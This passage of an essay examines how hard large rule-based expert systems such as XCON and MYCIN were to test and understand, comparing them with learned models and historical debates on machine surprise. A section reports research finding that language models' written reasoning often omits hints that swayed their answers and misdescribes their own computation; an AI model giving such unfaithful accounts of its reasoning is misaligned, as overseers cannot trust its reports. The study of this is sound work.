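XCON was therefore not at fault in all of the 40 percent of orders with reported problems. If each class made up a fifth of the reports, about 8 percent of orders produced false alarms, another 8 percent had bad input data, and faults in XCON's own rules or component descriptions affected about 24 percent. Errors that nobody noticed would add to the 24 percent.

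The trial had also found 12 mistakes in 50 orders, or 24 percent. The two figures probably match by coincidence, since orders had become more complex by June 1980 and McDermott's group had rewritten the program. Even so, the trial seems to have given a reasonable idea of how often XCON made mistakes. But it was wrong to expect that correcting those 12 errors would make mistakes much rarer in later orders, because new orders exposed different gaps.

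McDermott explained that XCON was still "a very inexperienced configurer" after the trial because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. He came to regard the problem reports as a form of continuous testing. Digital could test XCON this way because a supervisor checked each configuration before it went to the technicians, and because a mistake usually meant a delay in the factory. A hospital could not test MYCIN in the same way because its errors could harm patients.

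### Why the MYCIN group gave up on a guarantee

By 1984 the MYCIN group had tested rules both by checking their logic without running them and by trying them on cases. *Major Lessons from This Work* concludes that nobody can guarantee that such rules are correct and complete. The group attributed this to the nature of the medical knowledge, not to the experts who supplied it. Such knowledge consists largely of rules of thumb based on judgment and experience, and specialists disagree about it. The group found that logical checks helped find gaps but were not enough on their own, and it thought the best test of a rule base was to try it on cases.

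However, people tend to choose sensible test cases. John McCarthy, whose advice taker had inspired the group, once entered a case in MYCIN in which a male patient's culture came from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus, and the program accepted it. The group called the test malicious, but one of its own members had caused similar errors simply because they knew too little medicine.

MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but no rule connecting pregnancy with the site of a culture. A trial based on real patients would never have exposed the gap, because no hospital has records of an amniotic fluid culture from a man. A table of every combination of sex and culture site would have included this case among many ordinary ones, but someone would still have had to recognise which combinations were impossible.

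People also have to keep testing the program on cases for as long as they change its rules. *The Problem of Evaluation* warns that new rules can interact with old ones and spoil the program's advice on cases it used to handle well. The group therefore kept a library of old cases and ran them through the revised program overnight. The computer recorded every difference in the advice, and a knowledge engineer decided whether each was an improvement. These tests could catch new errors only on the cases in the library.

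### Testing only the combinations that matter

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have since found a way to learn much more from a limited number of tests. In *Pseudo-exhaustive Verification of Rule Based Systems*, Kuhn, Yaga and colleagues (2018) note that a simple expression in a rule may become thousands of lines of code, so organisations need to check that the code does what the rules require. They propose pseudo-exhaustive testing, which covers every combination of the values on which a decision depends and ignores combinations that make no difference to it.

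The method uses covering arrays, which are lists of tests arranged so that each test covers many combinations at once. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, but 13 well-chosen tests include all eight combinations for every set of three facts. If a fault depends on only three facts, at least one of the 13 tests will trigger it.

In *Rule Based Systems and the Intersection of Formal Methods and Testing*, Kuhn, Hu and colleagues apply this to rules that grant or deny access. Suppose a laboratory admits only people who have either a badge and safety training or an escort and a signed form.

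To test whether the door opens when it should, the tester tries each valid combination on its own. In the test for a badge and training, the person must not also have both an escort and a form. Otherwise, if the programmer had forgotten the rule about badges, the door would still open under the other rule and the tester would miss the mistake.

To test whether the door stays shut when it should, the tester uses a covering array that includes every pair of facts except the two pairs that grant access. Suppose the programmer mistakenly writes a rule that admits people with a badge and an escort. At least one test will include someone with a badge and an escort but no training or form. The door will open, so the tester will know something is wrong.

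Kuhn and colleagues calculate that 80 tests of the first type and 720 of the second are enough for 20 rules about 50 yes-or-no facts, where each valid combination involves at most three facts. Testing every combination of 50 such facts would take more than a quadrillion tests. More complicated decisions require more tests. If each fact has six possible values and each valid combination involves up to four facts, the number of tests of the second type rises to 187,860.

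The tests can still miss a mistake that shows up only when more facts coincide than the array covers. The method also treats the rules as the standard, so it can't show that the laboratory was right to require safety training. It suits decisions that depend on a few facts known at the start. In XCON, whether a component fitted could depend on hundreds of earlier placements, so it is hard to say in advance which facts a decision depends on.

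### Canada's pay system

In 2016 the Canadian government introduced Phoenix, a pay system with far more rules than XCON ever had. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), it was meant to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. Phoenix soon paid many of them the wrong amount or nothing at all. By September 2016, officials were working through a backlog of cases that affected 82,000 employees, according to a House of Commons of Canada transcript. One member of parliament described a worker whose contract had been extended. She was still being paid, but Phoenix had recorded her as having left her job, so she had lost her drug coverage.

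At the same meeting, Erin Weir, a member of parliament, asked why the government had tested only 16,000 of 80,000 possible pay scenarios (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Government Operations and Estimates*). Brigitte Fortin, the assistant deputy minister responsible for pay, replied that the 80,000 were business rules, not scenarios, and that the government had tested all of them within 16,000 scenarios, because one scenario can involve several rules. She considered this adequate by the standards of IBM, which had supplied the system.

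Fortin's correction matters because people who repeat Weir's version make it sound as if the government skipped four-fifths of the tests. But testing every rule at least once is a modest standard. The faults described in the previous sections came from interactions between rules that each worked properly alone. There are about 3.2 billion pairs among 80,000 rules, so for 16,000 scenarios to include every pair, each scenario would have to involve more than 600 rules. The rules in most pairs are unrelated and wouldn't need to be tested together, but somebody has to know which pairs do need testing.

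An official testified in July 2016 that the test scenarios had revealed too many critical defects the previous summer, so the government had postponed the launch (openparliament.ca, 2016). In September, the officials said that they had then met IBM every week to follow the repairs, and that IBM had told them in January 2016 that the system was ready.

The Auditor General's conclusion was harsher. According to a summary by NIK, Poland's national audit office, the department had not tested Phoenix as a whole system before introducing it, and so did not know whether it would work as intended. IBM had estimated the cost at 274 million Canadian dollars, but the approved budget was 155 million. IT Business' *Auditor general calls Phoenix pay system rollout an ‘incomprehensible failure’* reports that the executives in charge responded by removing critical functions and cutting back on tests.

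Fortin's answer and the audit can both be right, since a team can test every rule and still not test the whole system in operation. But the Phoenix case doesn't show that interactions between rules caused the wrong payments, because the government had also removed functions, trained people inadequately and had too few pay advisers. Its business rules may also not have been like XCON's, since Phoenix was based on PeopleSoft, a commercial payroll product, and the officials did not explain what they counted as a rule.

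### Rules that stop working when something else changes

A rule can also fail after it has passed every test. Hospitals now use many rules to warn physicians about problems such as drug interactions and overdue tests, and these rules usually run inside a much larger records system. Suppose one rule reminds physicians to check the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The reminders stop if somebody changes the drug's internal code in another system and nobody updates the rule.

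The rule is as readable as before and contradicts no other rule, but it no longer matches any patient taking the drug. Physicians are unlikely to notice, because the only sign is a missing warning. Hospitals can catch some of these failures by tracking how often each rule fires and investigating sudden changes.

Software can now prove many properties of rules written in a simple enough language. One example is Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may use which data or services. In 2025 Amazon released open-source tools that translate Cedar rules into logic and pass them to a solver. If an engineer rewrites a set of rules, the solver can either prove that the new set gives the same decision as the old one for every possible request or produce a request on which they differ. XCON's maintainers had no such assurance when they tidied up their rules.

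Cedar's designers made such proofs possible by leaving out much of what XCON needed. A Cedar rule can permit or forbid a request, but it can't change a fact that another rule will read, so an engineer never has to work out what earlier rules did to working memory. The order of the rules makes no difference, and a rule that forbids something always overrides one that permits it. But the engineer still has to decide who should have access. If the old rules mistakenly let former employees read confidential files, the solver's proof that the new rules grant the same access won't reveal the mistake.

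## Are rules easier to inspect than learned models?

The weaknesses of rule bases matter less if learned models are even harder to inspect. Most AI systems today are learned models, which get their behaviour from training on examples. The best-known type is the neural network, in which training adjusts a large set of numbers called weights. The network computes an answer from the input by repeatedly multiplying by weights and adding the results. Nobody chose the weights individually, and a single weight usually means nothing to a person. Even MYCIN's Rule 535, with its misleading condition about age, seems easy to inspect by comparison. But the rule sets that people recommend in place of neural networks are often far smaller than MYCIN's or XCON's.

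### A list of three rules

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions like granting bail or treating patients, organisations should use models that people can read instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. The usual way to explain an unreadable model is to build a second, simpler one that imitates its answers. Rudin points out that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original, people could use it instead.

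An imitation can also match a program's answers while using different factors. Suppose a program uses age and criminal record to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the American data Rudin has studied, so an imitation could reproduce most of the predictions by using race. A defendant would then read that the prediction was based on race, although the program never used it.

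Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of a further arrest. It takes more than 130 factors into account. Rudin compares it with a list of rules from CORELS, a learning algorithm she helped develop, which used records from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
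3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Florida data, this list and COMPAS have similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests. A judge can apply the list in seconds and see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves this out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it. A long questionnaire also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1 percent of entries at random, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

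CORELS and COMPAS don't fit a simple contrast between rules and learned models. CORELS learned its rule list from data, whereas experts designed COMPAS by hand. The CORELS list is transparent because it is short and public, and Rudin thinks people could understand COMPAS too if its developer published it.

CORELS keeps its lists short by minimising the error rate plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Rudin says that older methods, which add conditions one at a time, might use 200 conditions where five would do. She expects short, accurate models to exist in many fields because many different models usually fit limited data about equally well, and a large collection of good models is likely to include a simple one.

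Rudin writes that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that required a black box. Her argument is strongest for data in tables whose columns already mean something, such as age and number of offences. For images, she relies on neural networks designed to compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures.

Rudin's example also involves a single yes-or-no prediction, whereas XCON had to lay out a whole computer. A penalty on size would have removed every rule that never fired in McDermott's sample of 20 orders, including some that later orders would have needed. Her argument for short rule lists therefore doesn't automatically apply to large rule bases.

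### A large rule base with a full record

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, defend the use of much larger sets of rules. Their example is Cyc, a project that Lenat led for decades to write down common sense in formal logic. It contains tens of millions of statements, almost all of them general rules of thumb that its staff wrote by hand over about 2,000 person-years.

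In one example, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and someone asks Cyc whether the person is smiling. Cyc can combine rules such as these:

- A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- People are happy when they learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

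Together these give an argument that the person is smiling, and the chain of steps is also the answer to "why?". Cyc records the source of every fact and rule in the chain and translates the result into what Lenat and Marcus call somewhat stilted but readable English. They want repeated "why" questions to lead to increasingly fundamental knowledge. MYCIN could not provide this because nobody had stored the reasons behind its rules.

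They contrast this with language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text. Some of their examples are out of date. In 2023 a chatbot told them there was no way to know whether Romeo dies during *Romeo and Juliet*, but current models don't make that sort of mistake. The argument for recording each step doesn't depend on these examples, since there may be no usable account of how even an accurate model reached an answer.

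Even with a full record, a reader has a lot to judge. Most of Cyc's rules are true only by default, and its arguments can be a hundred steps long. Suppose each step is right 99 percent of the time, errors are independent, and one wrong step invalidates the conclusion. A hundred-step argument would then be sound only about 37 percent of the time, even though a reader checking any single step would almost always approve it. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge the danger of long chains, and Cyc searches for arguments against a conclusion as well as for it.

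The record also doesn't make Cyc predictable. A single step of reasoning could produce tens of billions of new conclusions, and over 1,100 specialised reasoning programs compete to work on each problem. Lenat says in a footnote that the team eventually noticed that the general theorem prover, kept as a last resort, had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, over decades. They switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. The builders could inspect every step in Cyc's arguments and still overlook a component that contributed nothing to them.

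Outsiders can't easily look for such problems, because Cyc is proprietary. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside the company as lukewarm and suggests this secrecy may be one reason. Lenat and Marcus's account is therefore mainly the builders' description of what they achieved.

### Working through a model by hand

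Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questions whether rules have any built-in advantage. He separates several meanings of "transparent". In one, which is close to readability, each part of the model has an intuitive explanation. In another, which he calls simulatability, a person can take the input and the model and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.

By the second standard, size matters more than form. A neural network with three inputs, two intermediate units and one output has 11 adjustable numbers, and a person with a calculator could work out its answer in a few minutes. To do the same for a typical XCON order, the person would have to carry out about 800 rule firings and search for the matching rules before each one. Lipton concludes that "unwieldy rule lists" and deep decision trees, in which a branching series of tests leads to an answer, could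 be less transparent than fairly compact neural networks.

Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the effort needed to work through one case. A tree with ten levels of yes-or-no tests can have 1,024 endings, but a person follows only ten tests to reach one of them. MYCIN had a similar advantage, because a physician could follow the few rules behind one conclusion without reading the other 400 or so. Someone who has to approve the whole rule base, or change it, can't limit their reading this way.

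His argument is about what people could do in principle, and he doesn't report an experiment. Rules are still easier to read. A person could calculate the tiny network's answer correctly without learning what any of the 11 numbers meant, while someone who reads only one MYCIN rule still learns something about medicine. The argument also doesn't extend to large neural networks, because leading language models have many billions of weights, too many for anyone to work through by hand.

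Researchers still use his categories. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts ordinary decision trees as simulatable only after limiting their depth.

### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, who directed AI research at Edinburgh, had worried about the same problem since the 1970s. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* explains his idea through a chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had computed the best move for every position and stored about four million of them in a table. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters took the queen's side, which should nearly always win, and repeatedly failed to beat the table. They wanted to know the main ideas behind its defence, but could get no explanation from Thompson or the program.

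A person could play from a printed copy of this table by looking up each position, but would not understand why any move was good. A program at the other extreme contains only the rules of chess and searches every sequence of moves to the end. Its method is easy to understand, but nobody can keep that many moves in mind. Other programs fall between these extremes and divide the endgame into smaller goals, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. Michie used the name "human window" for the range in which people can both understand a program's method and carry it out.

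He thought this mattered most where people had to supervise a machine. In the 1970s the Dutch steelmaker Hoogovens put a computer in control of a rolling mill and kept the operators on to take over if it malfunctioned. The operators could not understand what the machinery was doing, so they tended to interfere when it was working well. After they learned to leave it alone, they failed to step in when they should have.

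Michie did not think that putting a program into a rule-like form was enough to make it transparent. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985), he describes an experiment by Ross Quinlan, who had written a program that learns decision trees from examples. Quinlan gave it 715 positions from a rook-against-knight endgame and 49 features he had devised for it to test. In 34 seconds, the program produced a tree with 84 tests that decided whether the rook's side could capture the knight or give checkmate within two of its own moves. The tree ran five times faster than the best program Quinlan could write by hand, which had taken him months. But a chess master who examined the tree found it "completely opaque".

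A tree with 84 tests is small compared with XCON. Michie warned that cheap ways of producing code like this would add to an existing danger, because control software in many areas was "already more opaque than is safe". His examples were nuclear power stations and the American system for warning of a nuclear attack.

Michie's remedy was to divide large problems into smaller ones and learn a separate rule for each. WILLARD, a program for forecasting severe thunderstorms, had 30 modules, each with one decision rule. Michie says the program could fully explain its reasoning, but he doesn't report testing whether forecasters understood the explanations.

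In another of his examples, an expert did accept rules learned from data. The plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen had helped write rules for diagnosing 19 soybean diseases. Those rules were right in 83 percent of 376 test cases, while rules that a computer had learned from 307 earlier cases were right in over 99 percent. Jacobsen improved his own rules to 93 percent, then adopted the computer's as his reference material. Whether people can use learned rules therefore seems to depend heavily on how large the set of rules is and how it is organised.

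*NN2Rules* (2022) converts a neural network with only categorical inputs into a list of rules. The full list is as accurate as the network, but it is generally long. A person could read only the first few rules, which preserve most of the accuracy, but those rules are an approximation of the kind Rudin warns about.

### Experiments with rule sets of different sizes

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how people cope with increasingly complicated rules. They recruited 900 people online and divided them among six experiments. After they removed those who failed practice questions and a few who took very long breaks, each experiment had between 52 and 70 people.

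Participants read rules about which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so they could not rely on what they already knew. They had to predict a recommendation from the rules, check a given recommendation, or say whether changing a fact would make a recommendation right or wrong. The length experiments used rule sets of 2, 5 and 10 lines. The table gives the estimated effect on the time people took to answer correctly.

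| Change | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more term in each line's conclusion | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more new concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| Concepts written out in full instead of defined separately | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| Asking about a changed fact instead of a prediction (length experiments) | +13.7 s | +21.0 s |

None of the changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. This may be because participants were told to put accuracy before speed, and most of the careless participants had already been removed. Extra lines had a significant effect on speed in only one of the two settings. The published figures indicate that this was medicines, although the text names meals.

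The new concepts are the part most like a real rule base, because one line establishes a concept and another uses it, as with the parcel's need for padding or an organism's category. People were slower when they had to follow these links than when everything was in one longer line. But the figures for lines and concepts are not directly comparable, because participants needed every concept to answer but could skip most of the lines.

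The questions about a changed fact are the closest to a knowledge engineer's work. In the length experiments, the odds of answering them correctly were about 76 percent lower than for simple predictions with medicines, and 82 percent lower with meals. Even with ten lines or fewer, people found it harder to work out the effect of a change than to apply the rules as they stood.

The way rules are joined also affects how easily people can interpret them. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites an earlier study in which people interpreted separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than lists joined by "otherwise". Someone reading an "otherwise" list has to remember that every earlier rule has failed. Rudin's list is joined this way, but it has only three rules, so there is little to remember.

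Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested whether the rules a program had learned for winning a game could help people play it better. The game was noughts and crosses, disguised as a game about capturing islands. The main comparison included 58 people with middling scores on a first test. During practice, half saw only which moves were correct, and the other half also saw explanations based on the rules.

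The explanations helped with positions that a player could win in two moves. For wins in three moves, where the full rule had seven parts, people who saw the explanations did worse than those who worked alone. For wins in one move, the explanations made no clear difference. Ai and colleagues describe a "cognitive window", in which a rule must be short enough to learn and save effort compared with solving the problem directly. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) links this idea to Michie's.

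This is some evidence that a correct, readable explanation can do harm, but it comes from two groups of 29. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues also estimated the limit on a rule's length from answers collected in the same study, so they did not test it independently.

All these rule sets were tiny. At one second per line, XCON's 6,200 rules would add less than two hours to the time needed to answer a question, but Digital's maintainers clearly needed longer than that to understand them. Unlike XCON's rules, the lines in Lage and colleagues' experiments did not change a shared working memory, and nobody had to maintain them for years.

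### When a language model explains itself

A language model can explain its answers in fluent English, and many models in 2026 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These explanations can look like a better version of MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands. They can also include the justifications that MYCIN lacked, such as the reason for the tetracycline rule.

MYCIN's explanations came from a record of the rules the engine had used. A language model generates its reasoning the same way it generates any other text, one word or piece of a word at a time. The reasoning it has already written influences its answer, but so does everything else in the conversation, and the written reasoning might leave out whatever decided the answer.

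In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which the model changed its answer to match the hint. In most of these cases, the written reasoning did not mention the hint.

Another Anthropic team studied what happened inside a model when it added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum, while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer explained the school method of carrying the 1 well, but did not accurately describe what the model had done.

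A computer can log every multiplication a language model performs, and the log would be accurate but useless, like the list of register operations in Davis's chess example. MYCIN's rules were unusual because they were both the steps the program executed and statements a physician could read. The Anthropic team needed special tools and a lot of work to find meaningful steps in a network's computation of one sum.

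A model's written reasoning is still useful. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing down intermediate results, some of its reasoning has to appear in the text. A reader can also check a mathematical proof without knowing how the model found it. MYCIN's advice was harder to check this way because it rested on rules of thumb and uncertain evidence, so a physician had more need to know which rules produced it.

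### Rules written by language models

Language models could also make writing rules much less work. In 2025 Amazon released Automated Reasoning checks, a service in which a language model turns an organisation's written policy into logical rules. A person can read and correct the rules and try them on examples. When a chatbot later answers a question about the policy, a language model translates the question and answer into the rules' terms, and a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

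Suppose a policy grants parental leave to employees who have worked for a company for at least 12 months. A manager can easily check that the rule has the right number. But if an employee writes "I joined last spring", the language model has to work out whether 12 months have passed. If it gets this wrong, the solver will correctly apply the rule to a false fact. The rules are easier to check than a neural network, but the service still relies on a learned model to write them and to connect them to each case.

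Language models can also help with checking, as one did in the SHACR study of home automation. Lenat and Marcus suggest that language models and logical systems could test each other. In their view, people should be suspicious if a language model makes a prediction that no logical argument supports, or if a logical system reaches a conclusion unlike anything people have written.

Using language models to write rules may also bring back Michie's problem. XCON's maintainers struggled with about 60 changed rules a week, and a language model can write that many in minutes. It can help readers by giving the rules meaningful names, arranging them in small groups and citing a sentence of the policy for each. Someone still has to check that each cited sentence supports its rule and find out what the rules do together.

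## Did expert systems do only what they were programmed to do?

MYCIN and XCON are a good test of the old saying that computers do only what people program them to do, because people wrote every rule in both programs and neither learned from examples. If the saying is a good reason not to expect surprises from a computer, these two programs, at least, should not have surprised anyone.

The saying can mean several things:

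- **The code determines every step.** The program never departs from its instructions.
- **The programmers foresaw every result.** Nothing the program does would surprise the people who wrote it.
- **The programmers wanted every result.** Whatever the program does serves their purpose.

An expert system could follow its code exactly and still produce a result that nobody foresaw or wanted, so the saying that it did only what it was programmed to do offers little reassurance. The small configurer, for example, was following its code when it left out a disk cable.

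### Lovelace and Turing

People usually trace the saying to Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her claim was about methods. She can't have meant that people would foresee every result, because her notes include a procedure for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that mathematicians use in many formulas, and nobody would need an engine to calculate numbers they already knew.

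In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing answered a stronger version of this claim, that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had worked out too hastily what they would do or had forgotten an assumption he had made. The small configurer relied on a similar assumption, since it worked only when orders listed the tape drive first. Turing thought the stronger claim rested on a mistaken belief that a person who learns a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

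Turing expected critics to object that his surprise at what machines did came from his own mind and was no credit to the machine. That objection matters to whether machines are creative, but a maintainer has to deal with a missing cable either way.

### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener rejected the claim that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Wiener, an MIT mathematician, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought the claim encouraged people to assume they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

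Wiener's main example was a program that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. He granted that people could probably understand the elements of any machine's behaviour eventually, but perhaps not until long after the machine had finished its task. He compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. If the boy had needed to search the library for the right spell, he would have been too late.

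Another of his examples required no learning. The owner of an automatic bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt because it fills the warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy. The factory follows its instructions, but they don't match what the owner wants.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. The exchange reached the newspapers, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 headline in which IBM experts reassure readers that electronic brains will not take over. *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, on Today in Science History, quotes Samuel as saying that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out nothing that has not been put in, apart from rare malfunctions. He says that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones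 that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

MYCIN fits this description well, because its engine derived every subgoal from the rules, and a physician could use the WHY command to trace any subgoal back to the purpose of the consultation.

But Samuel's reply does not refute most of Wiener's argument. A program that beats its author at checkers has to make moves that the author did not foresee. Samuel wrote that the only alternatives to his view were to believe in magic or that the human will is an illusion, but a program can produce surprising results without either being true. The bottle factory bankrupts its owner without having a will.

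Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), Samuel judged that Wiener's fears had been "largely unjustified" and that computers had contributed greatly to human progress. This was reasonable given what had happened by then, but it did not address whether people would understand a program in time to correct it. With MYCIN and XCON, they usually had time, because a physician could reject MYCIN's advice and a supervisor checked XCON's configurations before the technicians used them.

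### Minsky's programs without a single programmer

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called it a "false belief" that computers do only what they are programmed to do, though he added that it was perfectly true in one sense. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, Minsky (1967) argued that people underestimated what computers could do because they confused the strict grammar of programming languages with the content a programmer could express in them.

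One of his examples is a program by Bertram Raphael that answered questions about facts people typed in. It had to determine whether "has" meant "owns" or "has as a part". Suppose the program has been told that John and Dick are people, that a chain is part of a bicycle, and that John owns a chain. If a user then types that Dick has a chain, the program correctly infers that Dick owns one, because it has a stored fact that another person owns one. But if the user mentions Dick's chain before John's, the only stored fact about chains is that they are parts of bicycles, so the program infers that the chain is part of Dick.

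Raphael published this weakness himself, so he had foreseen a result he did not want. Minsky compared the procedure for interpreting "has" to a court that the rest of the program consults in difficult cases. In a large program with many such procedures, each able to call on others, the programmer may have only a sketchy idea of when any of them will run.

Minsky also described how people lose track of a program by improving it. Warren Teitelman's PILOT system let a programmer change a program by adding advice. Teitelman used it on a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals eat any missionaries they outnumber. He added advice to reject any move that left missionaries on both banks with unequal numbers of missionaries and cannibals. Since there are three of each, extra missionaries on one bank mean that cannibals outnumber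 missionaries on the other.

A programmer could add this advice while knowing little about how the program chose its moves. But an earlier change might keep the program from consulting the advice in some situations, so a missionary would still get eaten. The programmer could then study the whole program and fix the cause, or add more advice for that situation. Minsky thought that after enough partly understood patches, the programmer "begins to hope instead of know".

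McDermott patched XCON in a similar way by splitting rules. Minsky also predicted that several people would independently add advice to the same program, and that it would become more effective even though none of them understood all of it. He objected to the phrase "what its programmer told it to do" because "There isn't any one programmer."

XCON closely matched Minsky's prediction. Many people wrote its rules, Charles Forgy designed the language and its conflict resolution strategies, and others supplied the component descriptions and the orders. Each person could explain their own contribution, but the finished configuration depended on everyone's. XCON is better evidence for the prediction than anything in Minsky's essay, which included no measurements and named no program that already fit the prediction.

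### Weizenbaum's incomprehensible programs

Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, took the same development as a warning. The chapter "Incomprehensible Programs" in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) develops an argument he had published four years earlier. Another chapter, "Science and the Compulsive Programmer", portrays the programmer as a lawgiver whose laws the program always obeys, but Weizenbaum worried that nobody might know what those laws amounted to.

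In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) described gigantic systems that teams of programmers built over many years. By the time anybody used such a system, most of its original programmers had left or moved to other work, and no person or small group understood how it worked. He had in mind the Pentagon's war games and the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. He expected that people would make decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly, and that the systems would become immune to change because any substantial modification would probably stop them working.

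Weizenbaum contrasted the Pentagon's systems with his father's habit of settling arguments by saying "it is written". He could at least read what was written, imagine its human author and disagree. He thought the Pentagon's systems had no authors in this sense, so nobody felt responsible for what they produced.

Weizenbaum made an exception for DENDRAL, an early expert system that analysed chemical compounds, and for a mathematics program called Mathlab. Both contained knowledge from explicit theories. If Mathlab had no programming errors, a user who thought one of its answers was wrong had to be disagreeing with a particular mathematical theory.

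MYCIN only partly fits either side, because it relied on rules of thumb but a physician could still read a rule and dispute it. XCON had many authors and grew beyond what any one person could understand, as Weizenbaum would have expected. But it did not become immune to change. Its maintainers altered about half the rules each year while keeping it in service, although the work became harder.

Weizenbaum's student Ronni Rosenberg argued in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980) that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose. An airline's reservation system might be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. Similarly, a technician could follow XCON's diagrams without knowing any of the rules that the maintainers struggled with.

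### What is true of a large rule base

The code determined every step XCON took, if "the code" includes the rules, the engine, the component descriptions and the customer's order. The same is true of Samuel's checkers program, since its learning procedure was also code. So a program isn't predictable just because code determines its every step.

It also doesn't mean that somebody gave an instruction for each result. For example, no rule told the small configurer to leave out the cable.

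Digital needed to predict what would happen when somebody changed one of XCON's rules, though it did not need to know each configuration before XCON produced it. Even if the maintainers had correctly predicted the effects of 99 percent of their roughly 3,100 changes a year, they would still have had about 31 surprises annually. Nobody measured how often they predicted correctly, but XCON's maintenance record shows that prediction became harder as the rule base grew.

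An expert system could do what its builders wanted and still produce results that its users did not want. XCON's builders wanted it to add any missing parts to every order, but this made its diagrams useless to technicians who were assembling only what the customer had ordered.

The designers had no preference about some results. For example, the order in which MYCIN asked about alcoholism and steroids followed the numbering of its rules.

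### The case for the saying

XCON's history still gives the saying considerable support. The factories' problem reports in 1980 involved wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing knowledge, bad order data and misunderstandings by the people reporting. These are all ordinary human errors or omissions. According to Bobrow and colleagues, Digital made a particular person responsible for correcting each kind of fault. They also report what the roughly 2,500 rules added after the prototype were for:

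| Purpose | Share of added rules |
|---|---|
| Major refinements of existing knowledge | Just under 40% |
| Minor refinements to improve the output | 10% |
| New types of computer | About 35% |
| New tasks, such as laying out cables | About 15% |

About half the rules added to XCON improved its knowledge of work it was already doing. When it made a mistake, people could usually find something they had left out of its rules and add it. Nothing in its recorded history suggests that it pursued aims of its own. It had no means of forming any, because its subtasks were symbols that rules placed in working memory.

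Halpern defends the saying in an essay in The American Scholar, under a heading taken from Lovelace. Halpern writes that the computer can't think and is valuable because it "preserves our thoughts in executable form". This describes a single XCON rule well. Somebody at Digital had learned that a certain module needed a certain regulator, and the rule applied that knowledge to every order.

The fault reports are weaker evidence than they appear, though. They had no separate category for rules that were right individually but wrong together, so an engineer who found such a combination would probably have recorded an incorrect rule or missing knowledge. Bobrow and colleagues mention that a repair could mean redesigning a set of rules because of how it interacted with earlier rules, but they don't say how often this happened. Almost any mistake can also be described afterwards as "missing knowledge".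 For example, once somebody knows that a cable is missing, they can easily say that the program needed a rule about cables.

### Authorship without foresight

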